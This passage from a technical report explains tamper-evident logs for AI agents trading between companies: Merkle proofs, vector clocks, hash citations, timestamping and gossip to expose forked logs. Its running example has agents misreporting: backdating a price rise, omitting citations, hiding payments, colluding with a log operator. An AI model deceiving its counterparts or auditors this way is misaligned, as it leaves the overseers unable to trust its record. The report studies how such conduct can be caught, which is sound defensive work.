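        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
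   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from internal nodes. Without them, the operator could concatenate h5 and h6 and pass the result off as an entry, because its leaf hash would equal h56. The same root could then represent a log of eight real entries or four meaningless ones.

If B and the operator change entry 4, then h4, h34, h1234 and R8 all change. The operator can recompute these four hashes as easily as it could recompute a chain. As before, the protection comes from a checkpoint that someone else holds, which now contains the root instead of the last chain hash.

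### Proving that entry 5 is in the log

Suppose that an arbitrator asks C why it paid 900. C points to entry 5, in which A told it to. The arbitrator has a checkpoint with the root R8 but none of the entries. C obtains an inclusion proof from the operator, which consists of three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. The arbitrator then climbs from entry 5 to the root:

1. h5 = H(0x00 ‖ entry 5)
2. h56 = H(0x01 ‖ h5 ‖ h6)
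3. h5678 = H(0x01 ‖ h56 ‖ h78)
4. root = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result equals R8, entry 5 is in the log, in fifth place. If C had changed "900" to "1,100", h5 would be different, and C would have to find replacement hashes that still led to R8, which is practically impossible with a sound hash function.

The proof reveals only hashes of the other entries, but short entries are easy to guess. Anyone who suspects that entry 6 reads "C pays 900" can hash those words and compare the result with h6. Companies that want to keep entries private should add a long random value to each one before hashing it.

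### Proving that eight entries extend six

An inclusion proof concerns one checkpoint. D may have kept a checkpoint from when the log had six entries, and now receives one for eight. D needs to check whether the first six entries are unchanged.

A tree does not need a full set of leaves. The rule in RFC 9162 is that the left side takes the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries. For six entries, the left side has four and the right side has two, so the old root was:

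`R6 = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56)`

The operator sends D a consistency proof, which again contains three hashes: h1234, h56 and h78. D uses them to recompute both roots.

1. D computes H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56) and compares it with R6 from the old checkpoint.
2. D computes h5678 = H(0x01 ‖ h56 ‖ h78).
3. D computes H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678) and compares it with R8 from the new checkpoint.

D can make both comparisons without seeing any log entries, and both must succeed with the same h1234 and h56. If the operator had rewritten entry 4 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different h1234. Sending the old value would then fail the comparison with the new root, and sending the new value would fail the comparison with R6.

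The same method detects the later removal of entries 7 and 8. If D holds the checkpoint for eight entries, the operator cannot present a six-entry log as current without contradicting the checkpoint it signed.

### Proof sizes and speed

Doubling the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of a thousand entries needs at most 10 hashes and one of 80 million needs at most 27, which is 864 bytes with the common 32-byte hash. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the inclusion proof's maximum.

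Crosby and Wallach measured an early version of the tree on four million system log events from thirteen university servers, replayed twenty times to make 80 million. A proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes. This was larger than the RFC 9162 figure because each node also carried search data and the proof contained a second path through the tree.

On one processor core, the program added 1,750 events per second, and signing took 83% of that time. They estimated that moving signing to other machines would raise the rate to 10,500 events per second. They also suggested signing only one checkpoint for every 16 events under heavy load, which is safe because a later checkpoint covers the earlier entries. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, almost as much as the events.

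The slowest operation was fetching old evidence. The program produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent events in memory, but only 32 per second when it had to read from all over the disk. These figures come from a 2009 desktop machine, and current hardware would do much better. Even at the 2009 speeds, the cryptography was unlikely to be the bottleneck for agents, which often take seconds to choose an action.

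### Searching and deleting without losing the proof

An auditor often wants a group of entries, such as every payment above 1,000, and the operator could leave one out of its answer. Crosby and Wallach prevent this by storing a summary at each node of the tree and including it in the hashes. For payments, the summary is the largest amount below the node.

In the deal, h5678 would carry 900 and h34 would carry 1,100. The operator can answer the query with entry 4 and skip the right half of the tree, because the auditor can see that nothing there exceeds 900. This proves only that the answer contains every matching entry in the log. If C logged a payment of 1,100 as 900, the search would miss it.

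The same summaries let an operator delete old entries and show that it removed only those it was allowed to. In one test, Crosby and Wallach kept the events from a single server, about 2% of the log, and could discard 95% of the tree. This helps companies that must erase personal data after a fixed period. But the operator can no longer produce proofs for checkpoints from the deleted stretch, so auditors have to finish with those checkpoints before the deletion.

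### What the proofs establish

Crosby and Wallach state that if a valid consistency proof links two checkpoints, and valid inclusion proofs show an entry at the same position under each, the two entries must be identical. For a reader who holds a checkpoint, this means nobody has edited, removed, inserted or moved anything among the entries the checkpoint covers.

The guarantee depends on which checkpoint the reader holds. If A's latest checkpoint covers only three entries, the operator can still rewrite entry 4 without contradicting it. Crosby and Wallach therefore want each party to send its new checkpoint to an auditor as soon as it adds an entry, so that the party cannot later conspire with the operator to retract the entry.

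Certificate Transparency logs also return a signed timestamp for each certificate they accept, before it appears in a checkpoint. Anyone with that timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence against the log. Without a similar receipt, A would have trouble showing that it submitted its acceptance.

The proofs do not expose D's false shipment entry, because it would get an inclusion proof like any other entry. They also do not expose C's unlogged payment, because it has no leaf in the tree, or show that A and D received the same checkpoint. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log could show different readers inconsistent views, and that their auditing methods would not catch this.

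### Two systems for agents

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records what AI agents do on a person's own computer. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks the agent's permissions and budget, adds an entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt with the entry's position and hash. To test the tree, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and altered the third of five entries directly in the database. The altered entry's inclusion proof then failed against the original root.

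Recording an action took about 0.7 milliseconds if the agent only read something and 1.3 milliseconds if it changed something. PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second, which is enough for one person's agents. An inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries was only 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because PunkGo first loaded every hash in the tree, although the method needs only a handful. This flaw in the program also slowed down each new entry, and Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries.

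PunkGo's bigger limitations concern trust. The agent runs its own commands and reports the results, so the tree preserves the agent's claim whether or not it is true. PunkGo also doesn't log the actions it refuses. In one test, it logged the fifteen permitted actions but not the five forbidden ones, which an auditor looking for a misaligned agent would want on record. In the sequence of steps Zhang describes, PunkGo stops a forbidden action before deducting from the agent's budget. This conflicts with Zhang's argument that agents will not probe the limits for long because each attempt uses up budget.

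Anyone with administrator rights can also stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export signed checkpoints but does not yet send them to anyone else. PunkGo could protect C's company from C, but without outside checkpoints it would not protect A from C's company.

*Agent Flight Recorder* links entries in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 entries and hashes each tree's root together with the previous combined hash. Because it is meant for disputes between organisations, it publishes each new combined hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. The entries themselves stay private.

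In tests with simulated agents, recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per entry. One entry in a hundred took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the program had to finish a tree and sign a transaction.

| Entries per published root | Time until publication, at one entry per second | Cost for 100,000 entries on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
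|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The developers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed typical prices, so the dollar amounts are only a guide. Until a root is published, an intruder can still rewrite the entries it will cover. An operator could also delay publishing on purpose, and no one would notice unless someone was watching.

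With published roots, the system detected all the simulated edits, deletions and reorderings, including changes to the last entry. The blockchain is not essential to that result. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that a shared transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on one in advance. A, B, C and D know each other before the deal starts, so they can agree on one. A blockchain makes more sense for companies whose agents meet without prior arrangement.

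### Damage that looks like tampering

A Merkle tree detects any change to its entries, including an accidental one. According to Andrew Ayer, a bit flipped in the leaf hash of entry 65,562,066 in Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert. The log could never again supply a list of entries that matched a checkpoint covering that entry. An outsider would see the same mismatch if the operator had altered an entry and couldn't produce the original.

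The error looked accidental because only one bit of the hash was wrong, and editing an entry changes about half the bits of its hash. The bad hash would also have been useless to a forger, who could not have made an entry to match it. This evidence is not conclusive, though, because an operator who only wanted to make an entry impossible to verify could have flipped the bit deliberately.

Whether the operator can repair the damage depends on when it occurs. *Handing random bitflips*, a discussion among developers of log software, explains that if a stored entry changes after the log has computed its leaf hash, the tree is still correct and the operator can restore the entry from a good copy. *Oak 2022*, an incident report from March 2022 on a log run by the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, identified 370 corrupted entries among about 160 million. The operator retrieved the correct data for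 all 370 from a mirror kept by Google.

If an entry changes before the log hashes it, the tree commits to the wrong data. DigiCert (2023) had to retire another log, Nessie2024, after a flipped bit caused a mismatch between part of one entry and the certificate it came from. Correcting the entry would have changed a root that the log had already signed.

The same fault in the four-company log could be expensive. The digits 1 and 9 differ by one bit in the usual encoding of text, so a single flip could turn B's 1,100 into 9,100. The inclusion proof for the false price would verify but B's signature on the entry would not, which is one more reason for agents to sign their own entries. The operator should check that signature again after storing the entry and recompute the root from the stored data before signing a checkpoint, because a bad root is much easier to discard before anyone has a copy.

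### Keeping signatures valid for years

Today's signatures may be forgeable by the time a dispute reaches court, but the hashes should last longer, because quantum computers threaten common signature schemes, such as RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, much more than they threaten hash functions. A Merkle root would still commit to its entries, but a forger could sign a rival checkpoint and backdate it to 2026.

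The companies can prevent this by renewing the evidence while the old signatures are still secure:

1. Take the latest checkpoint, including the operator's signature, and give it to an outside timestamping service.
2. The service hashes the checkpoint, adds the date and signs the result with a stronger algorithm.
3. Store the timestamp with the log, and repeat the process before the new algorithm weakens in turn.

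A court can then see that the checkpoint existed before anyone could forge it. One renewal covers the whole log, including the agents' own signatures if the entries contain them. Crosby and Wallach mention a low-tech version, in which the operator regularly publishes the latest root in a newspaper. But if the hash function starts to weaken, timestamping the old root isn't enough. The companies have to hash all the original entries again with a new function, so they must have kept those entries.

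Recent discoveries have made this more urgent. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the findings were theoretical and did not threaten current systems. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them, starting with critical systems.

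The discoveries that US agencies announced on 2 December concern cryptography already in use, but the agencies did not say publicly which algorithms are affected. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the National Security Agency's advice that P-256 and the Curve25519 family, two widely used kinds of elliptic curve, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, because the agency already preferred other algorithms in its earlier guidance. Many logs sign their checkpoints with one of these curves. Timestamping existing checkpoints takes little work, so there's not much reason to wait for an answer.

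The official timetable is slower. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030. It will disallow both after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). A log that starts now and keeps its records for ten years will still hold them after both dates.

Post-quantum signatures take up more space. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main lattice-based standard, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Adding one to every 512-byte record in *Agent Flight Recorder* would make the log almost six times as large. Agents that act often could instead sign the root of a small tree over a batch of their own entries, though each entry would then go unsigned for a short time.

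Checkpoints are less of a problem because the operator signs them much less often. The operator could use SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, which relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are larger still, at 7,856 bytes or more, but their security does not depend on lattices, and the log already needs a secure hash function. In April 2026, NIST published a draft with additional versions for keys that sign a limited number of times, as checkpoint keys do. During the changeover, an operator can sign each checkpoint with both an old and a new algorithm. If readers require both signatures, a forger has to break both algorithms.

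## Proving the order of actions by different agents

A Merkle tree fixes the position of every entry, but the positions show only the order in which the log accepted the entries. If A accepted B's quote at 10:02 and A's harness submitted the entry two minutes later, a price rise that B sent at 10:03 could appear before the acceptance in the log. In certificate logs, positions may not even show the order of acceptance. Laurie and colleagues define an entry's timestamp as the time the log accepted it, but they do not require entries to be in chronological order.

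The timestamp inside an entry does not prove when the entry was written, because the agent or its harness sets it. Agent B can put 10:01 on a message it wrote at 10:03, and the signature will still verify. To test B's claim that it raised its price before agent A accepted, an auditor needs evidence that B does not control.

### What "before" means without a clock

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that needs no clocks. One event *happened before* another in any of these cases:

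1. Both took place in the same process (here, the same agent), and the first came earlier there.
2. The first was the sending of a message, and the second was the receipt of that message.
3. The first happened before some third event, which happened before the second.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. They may be an hour apart on a wall clock, but neither could have influenced the other through the system's messages.

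This order does not capture influence that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person submits a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who submits a second request there. The computers may rank the second request first, because the call took place outside the system. The same could happen if B's manager phoned D's manager about the shipment.

Lamport offers two remedies. The caller can pass on the first request's timestamp so that the friend can ask for a later one, or the computers can keep their physical clocks closely synchronised. The second remedy requires the clocks to differ by less than the shortest time a message could take to travel between them. The main obstacle is that the method assumes every participant reports its clock honestly. Clock hardware is a smaller obstacle, since Lamport puts the error of a typical crystal clock at one part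 in a million or less, which is at most about a tenth of a second per day.

### Counters that a liar can misstate

A logical clock is a counter that follows the happened-before order. *Chrono* (2023), which describes a network built around such clocks, explains that an agent adds one to its counter for each event and attaches the result to every message it sends. When the agent receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the message's value.

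A vector clock keeps a separate number for each agent. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), Fidge and Mattern invented it independently. An agent adds one only to its own number. When it receives a message, it also raises the other numbers to match any higher ones in the message. For the start of the deal, both clocks would run as follows.

| Event | Counter | Vector (A, B) |
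|---|---|---|
| A asks for a price | 1 | (1, 0) |
| B receives the request | 2 | (1, 1) |
| B quotes 900 | 3 | (1, 2) |
| A receives the quote | 4 | (2, 2) |
| A accepts | 5 | (3, 2) |
| B receives the acceptance | 6 | (3, 3) |
| B raises the price | 7 | (3, 4) |

Now suppose the two messages crossed, so B raised the price before the acceptance reached it. B's counter would then be 4, lower than A's 5, although the two events are concurrent. If one event happened before another, a simple counter always gives it the lower number, but an event with a lower number did not necessarily happen first.

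The vector clock avoids this problem. One event happened before another exactly when no number in its vector is higher than the matching number in the other's and at least one is lower. If the messages crossed, B's vector would be (1, 3). The vector for A's acceptance is (3, 2), which is higher in the first position and lower in the second, so an auditor can see that the events were concurrent.

Both clocks fail if B lies. After receiving the acceptance, B can still label its price rise with counter 4 or vector (1, 3), as if the messages had crossed. B does not need to forge anything from A, because it still has the older message in which A's number was 1. *Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (2024) describes cases where a dishonest process misstates its vector even though signatures prevent it from changing any number but its own. B can also push the counters up by sending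 a message numbered, say, one million, because the rules require A to continue from there.

*Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (Kleppmann and Howard, 2020) describes another attack, in which a dishonest participant gives two messages the same vector. If B quoted 900 to A and 1,100 to D with the same vector, A and D could compare their clocks, find them equal and wrongly conclude that they had received the same messages.

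### Citing the hashes of earlier messages

Kleppmann and Howard replace the numbers with hashes. Each message consists of its content, the hashes of the messages it follows, and the sender's signature over both. The hash of A's acceptance covers A's signature, so B can't compute or guess it before A signs the acceptance. Any message from B that includes this hash must therefore have come after the acceptance.

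A sender cites only the latest messages, meaning those that no other message it knows of has cited, because these lead back to all the others it has seen. If the receiver lacks a cited message, it asks for that message before accepting the new one. The citations can't form a loop, because that would require two different inputs with the same hash.

If all four agents follow this rule, the deal produces this graph, in which each arrow runs from a cited entry to the entry that cites it:

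```
1 --> 2 --> 3 --> 4 ----------> 7 --> 8
             \                 /
              +--> 5 --> 6 ---+
```

B signed entry 4, the price rise, which contains the hash of entry 3, the acceptance. The acceptance therefore already existed when B raised the price, and an auditor can reject B's claim to the extra 200 without relying on a clock. The auditor could also reject it if the log operator had put entry 4 ahead of entry 3, because entry 4 would then contain the hash of a later entry.

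In entry 5, A tells C to pay 900. The log lists entry 4 before entry 5, but no path in the graph connects them, so B can't use their order in the log to argue that A had read the new price when it ordered the payment.

A citation is better evidence of the order of an agent's messages than of what the agent knew, because B's harness could have inserted the hash of the acceptance without passing the text to the model. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) goes further and treats a citation as the citing agent's admission that it acted on the cited message. This is reasonable only if the companies agree to it in advance.

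### When neither message cites the other

If entry 4 cites only the original quote, the graph branches:

```
          +--> 3  (A accepts 900)
1 --> 2 --|
          +--> 4  (B raises the price to 1,100)
```

Either the messages crossed, or B had read the acceptance and left out the inconvenient citation. The graph is the same in both cases.

The companies can make such an omission harder by requiring agents to acknowledge important messages. B would have to sign an acknowledgement that cites the acceptance, and each later message from B would have to cite, directly or indirectly, the one B signed before it. If B then wrote a price rise that cited only the quote, B would have signed both the acknowledgement and the price rise as its next message after the quote, and that contradiction would prove misbehaviour.

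B could avoid this by never acknowledging the acceptance. The log can help by rejecting any entry that doesn't cite a checkpoint from, say, the last 30 seconds. Once A's acceptance has been in the log for longer than that, B can't log a price rise without citing a checkpoint that covers the acceptance. Citing the checkpoint doesn't prove that B read the acceptance, so the companies should also agree that an acceptance takes effect once the log includes it.

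If the messages crossed, cryptography cannot determine which one should take precedence. Lamport breaks ties between equal counters using an arbitrary ranking of the participants. This gives everyone the same list, but it would be a poor way to decide who owes 200. It would be better to require each quote to state how long it stays open, so that B could not withdraw the 900 quote during that time. The companies could also vote on a single order, though that works only if few enough of them are dishonest.

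### Bracketing an entry between two times

Outside evidence can sometimes establish the order of two entries that don't cite each other. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain how to set an earliest and a latest time for a document's creation. Proving that it was written after a certain moment requires it to contain something that nobody could have predicted before then. Proving that it existed by a certain moment requires it to have caused an event by then that others could observe.

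An outside timestamping service, of the kind that can renew old signatures, provides the later limit on when A wrote an entry. Under the internet standard *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), A sends the service only the entry's hash, and the timestamp can state its accuracy. If the timestamp reads 10:02:05 with an accuracy of one second, the service signed it no later than 10:02:06.

To establish the earliest time the entry could have been written, agent A includes an unpredictable public value in it, such as a random number that a public service publishes every 30 seconds. Suppose both agents do this and all timestamps are accurate to one second.

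| Entry | Public value dates from | Timestamp | Agent wrote the entry between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: A accepts | 10:02:00 | 10:02:05 | 10:02:00 and 10:02:06 |
| 4: B raises the price, with a recent value | 10:03:00 | 10:03:10 | 10:03:00 and 10:03:11 |
| 4: B raises the price, with an old value | 10:01:30 | 10:03:10 | 10:01:30 and 10:03:11 |

With the recent value, the brackets do not overlap, so A accepted at least 54 seconds before B wrote the price rise. The brackets overlap if B uses the old value, and the order cannot be determined. B therefore has a reason to use an old value, so the log should reject entries whose value is out of date.

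According to Adams and colleagues, timestamps alone can order two entries only if they differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, which is two seconds here. This minimum gap does not apply if the service marks its timestamps as strictly ordered.

The timestamping service could also lie. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) limit this by linking each timestamp to the one before and telling each client who made the next request. To back-date B's price rise, the service would have to insert it among timestamps that other clients already hold. To forward-date it, the service would need details of requests it has not yet received. The remaining attack is to fabricate a chain so long that a challenger gives up before reaching a genuine timestamp.

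Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) points out that the protection against forward-dating works only if future requests are uncertain in a way that the service can't control. A service used only by B and agents cooperating with it would not meet this condition. Neither would a public random value whose publisher might give B future values in advance.

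Haber and Stornetta also describe a method that needs no central service. The document's hash determines a random set of clients, and each signs the document with the time. If half the clients were dishonest and the set contained 40, a forger would need about a trillion attempts on average to find a document whose signers were all dishonest. The method could work in a large network of agents, but not among four companies.

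### Entries written early and kept back

A timestamp shows that an entry existed at a given time, but it doesn't show that anyone received it. B could timestamp a price rise at 10:01, keep it secret and reveal it only if A accepted the lower price. The timestamp would be genuine, and the service would have received only a hash. The companies should therefore treat a price change as taking effect when A receives it or the log includes it, regardless of its timestamp.

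C could also make a payment at 10:05 and log it at 10:30 with a fresh public value. The bracket would date the entry correctly but not the payment. Haber and Stornetta warn that when time passes between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against back-dating.

They suggest making the timestamp part of the event itself. For example, a telephone switch couldn't process a call without linking information from the previous call, and they propose the same for stock trades and currency exchanges. The gateway that holds the bank credentials could refuse to pay unless C's request cites a current checkpoint, then log the bank's reference number as soon as the payment goes through. The payment itself would then fall between the two entries, provided that C had no other way to pay.

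### Logs that store one another's checkpoints

The four companies might prefer to keep separate logs. Maniatis and Baker's *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* shows how parties that don't trust one another can still compare the order of their entries. From time to time, party A sends party B a checkpoint and a consistency proof. B stores the checkpoint and returns a receipt proving that B's next checkpoint depends on it. Everything in A's log up to A's checkpoint therefore came before anything B adds after B's next checkpoint. B sends its own checkpoints to A in the same way.

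In Maniatis and Baker's example, A wants to place step 2 of B's log on its own timeline. An earlier receipt shows that A's step 1 came before B's step 1, and a later checkpoint from B shows that B's step 3 came before A's step 5, so B's step 2 happened between A's steps 1 and 5. If A's log advances one step per minute, A knows the time to within four minutes. More frequent exchanges would narrow the range but take more work. In their tests, a few hundred services could exchange checkpoints using 2% to 8% of the processing power of an ordinary PC of the time.

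A four-minute range would not settle a dispute about messages sent a minute apart, so agents that bargain quickly would need to exchange checkpoints every few seconds. The method is more useful for preserving evidence. If B's company shut down, A could still show roughly when B made its entries, because the relevant checkpoints would be in A's own log.

B could still keep two versions of its log and send checkpoints from one to A and from the other to C. Maniatis and Baker's method does not detect this. By doing this, B can make the order of its own entries impossible to establish, but it can't change the order of entries in honest agents' logs.

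### An operator that delays one agent's entries

With a single shared log, the operator could favour B by delaying A's acceptance until B's price rise is recorded. The signed receipts that certificate logs return also limit such delays, because in each one the log's operator commits to including the entry within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Google introduced the receipts for convenience, because without them a website with no valid certificate might have had to wait up to 24 hours for a log to include a new one.

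A day is far too long for agents that close a deal in seconds. The usual limit for certificate logs has been 86,400 seconds, which is exactly a day, but DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, announced that logs of a newer design must promise one minute or less. Their receipts also state the entry's position, so the log has to choose the position before it signs. For the four-company log, the check would work like this:

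1. A submits its acceptance and receives a receipt for position 3, dated 10:02:05, with a maximum delay of one minute.
2. A requests a checkpoint dated 10:03:05 or later and an inclusion proof for position 3.
3. If the operator has put B's price rise there instead, the receipt and the checkpoint contradict each other. The operator signed both, so A has proof of misbehaviour.

The operator can't excuse an old checkpoint by claiming that nothing has changed since. Laurie and colleagues require a log with no new entries to sign its old root again with a new timestamp before the maximum delay runs out.

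The companies' agreement should say that by the deadline, readers must be able to fetch both the entry and a signed checkpoint that covers it. In *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion of the rules for certificate logs, one participant complains that the standard then in force was not clear about what must happen by the deadline. At a minimum, the log must sign a checkpoint that covers the entry, but it could publish that checkpoint later.

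Someone also has to check the log. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that Google's browser team runs to test whether logs include certificates and stay consistent. The team's engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. In the deal, A's software could request the inclusion proof as soon as the minute is up, before it tells C to pay.

None of this helps if the operator ignores A's submission and never signs a receipt, because A then cannot show that the operator broke a promise. A should set a short time limit for the receipt. If no receipt arrives in time, A can send its acceptance to an outside timestamping service, submit it to a second log and ask D to submit a copy to the first. The entry may still appear after B's price rise in the shared log, but the outside timestamp will show that A's acceptance existed first.

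## Catching a log that shows different histories to different readers

An operator that wants to help B can do so without delaying A's entries by keeping two logs, one for A and one for the auditor, that each pass every check.

### Two logs that both verify

Suppose B signs two versions of entry 2, one quoting 900 and one quoting 1,100, and also two versions of entry 4. The operator builds a Merkle tree for each reader and copies the other six entries into both. In the table, a prime mark (′) shows a hash that differs in the auditor's tree.

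| | A's log | Auditor's log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 | B quotes 900 | B quotes 1,100 |
| Entry 3 | A accepts | A accepts |
| Entry 4 | B raises the price to 1,100 | B confirms 1,100 |
| Inclusion proof for entry 5 | h6, h78, h1234 | h6, h78, h1234′ |
| Consistency proof from six entries to eight | h1234, h56, h78 | h1234′, h56, h78 |
| Signed root | R8 | R8′ |

In the auditor's log, A seems to have agreed to 1,100 and to owe B another 200. Each inclusion proof leads to the root its reader holds, and both consistency proofs verify. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Think Global, Act Local* that an operator can always give readers different logs that pass these checks if the readers communicate only with the operator, because it can run each version of the log honestly.

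The trick works here because A's acceptance does not identify the quote. If the acceptance (entry 3) cited the hash of entry 2, as Kleppmann and Howard's method requires, the auditor would look for a quote with that hash and find none. The operator would then have to hide from the auditor the acceptance and every later entry whose citations lead back to the 900 quote, which in this deal means everything after entry 2.

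### Why the operator cannot rejoin the two logs

Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, concede that readers cannot immediately notice every misbehaviour by a server. If the server hides a new entry from a reader that has no other source of information, the reader sees exactly what it would see if nobody had written the entry.

They defined a weaker guarantee called *fork consistency*. If the server hides even one change by one user from another, the two users will never again see each other's changes. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) built a file system with this property in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*. It ran about as fast as NFS, a standard network file system that trusts its server.

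A Merkle log provides much of the same protection. If A and the auditor accepted the same ninth entry under the same root, that root would have to commit to both h1234 and h1234′ in the same place, which would require two different inputs with the same hash. The operator therefore has to keep the two versions of the log separate for as long as anyone reads them. One honest comparison of checkpoints made after the fork will expose the fork, even years later.

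However, the operator of a plain Merkle log can copy A's later entries into the auditor's version. A and the auditor would keep seeing each other's activity and would have no reason to compare checkpoints. SUNDR prevents this, and the four companies can too by requiring every entry to cite a recent checkpoint. If A's next entry cites R8, it will not match a log whose eight-entry root is R8′. The operator must then either expose the fork or hide everything A writes from then on.

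### Gossip, step by step

Readers of a log *gossip* when they exchange the checkpoints they were shown, so that a fork comes to light. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, designed two protocols for web browsers and websites. Between A and D, the simpler one would work like this:

1. A and D each keep the largest checkpoint they have verified and attach it to the messages they already send each other.
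2. Each checks the operator's signature on the checkpoint it receives.
3. If the two checkpoints cover the same number of entries, their roots must match. If one has a later date, it must cover at least as many entries as the other.
4. If the sizes differ, the receiver asks the operator for a consistency proof.
5. If the proof verifies, the receiver keeps the larger checkpoint and discards the smaller one.

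Once a proof has linked the two checkpoints, a reader can safely discard the smaller one, because the larger one will reveal any fork that the smaller one would have.

Two signed checkpoints with the same size but different roots prove misbehaviour. Anyone with the operator's public key can check them, so Chuat and colleagues have participants stop trusting the log and pass both checkpoints on at once.

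The evidence is weaker when the sizes differ. An operator that has forked the log can't produce a valid consistency proof, but it can send an invalid one or stop answering. Operators of certificate logs don't sign these proofs, so D could have invented the invalid one, and a network fault could explain the silence. In either case, D sends out a warning, and each recipient asks the operator for the same proof before passing the warning on. Many independent confirmations are strong evidence against the operator, but not proof.

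A reader with a full copy of the entries can expose conflicting histories without the operator's help. Suppose the auditor holds all eight entries under R8′, and A has an older checkpoint with the six-entry root R6. The auditor publishes the hashes h1234′, h56 and h78. Anyone can combine them to get R8′, which the operator signed. The first two hashes alone give the root that log had at six entries. This root differs from the R6 that the operator signed for A, so the operator has signed two conflicting histories.

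Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with one client in a thousand taking part. When clients exchanged single checkpoints, they had to make extra connections to the log to fetch missing consistency proofs, equal to 8.6% of their secure web connections. This dropped to 0.006% in the second protocol, where each message contains two checkpoints and the proof that links them. Fewer requests also make it harder for the operator to work out which clients are gossiping and show the false log only to the others.

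With the second protocol, about 70% of participants held a checkpoint less than a day old. A delay of up to a day would be far too long for an agent about to make a payment, but agents in the middle of a deal exchange messages every few seconds, and each message can include a checkpoint.

### Gossip on the web

Browser makers did not adopt the idea on any scale. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2015) proposed three mechanisms for Certificate Transparency. In the first, browsers return the logs' receipts to the websites that presented them, and the websites share them with auditors. In the second, browsers leave checkpoints on websites for other browsers to pick up. In the third, a browser deals directly with an auditor it trusts. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018) were still revising the draft, but it then expired, and the IETF lists it as no longer active.

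*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed a design meant to work without changing browsers. Routers and similar equipment would collect the unencrypted checkpoints that pass through them and compare them for everyone on the network.

In 2020, Meiklejohn and colleagues found "next to no deployment in the wild" of any gossip protocol. They blamed designs that needed a blockchain, communication among many parties, or major changes to the internet. There is little sign that deployment has increased since. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) still lists the lack of a suitable channel as an obstacle, and adds that gossip can reveal who is talking to whom.

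Certificate Transparency instead relies on spreading certificates over several logs and on central checking, such as the Chrome team's monitoring program. But central checking can miss a fork if the operator recognises the checker's requests and answers them from the clean version of the log. The four companies have an easier task than browser makers because their log has few readers, who already know and talk to each other.

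### How many peers to ask

Suppose ten agents share a log, and the operator shows one of them a false version. Four of the other nine conspire with the operator and will claim to have seen whatever checkpoint the deceived agent holds. The remaining five are honest and have the true version.

The deceived agent picks three of the nine at random. There are 84 possible groups of three, and four consist entirely of conspirators, so the agent misses the fork with probability 4/84, or about 4.8%. The probability that it misses the fork in two independent rounds is about 0.2%.

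These figures assume that the operator deceived only one agent. If the operator also showed the false version to two of the honest peers, six of the nine peers would confirm it. In general, if *k* of the nine would confirm the false version and the agent asks *n* of the nine, the probability of missing the fork is C(*k*, *n*) / C(9, *n*), where C(*k*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* peers from *k*.

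| Peers asked in one round | Chance of missing the fork if four peers would confirm it | Chance if six would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

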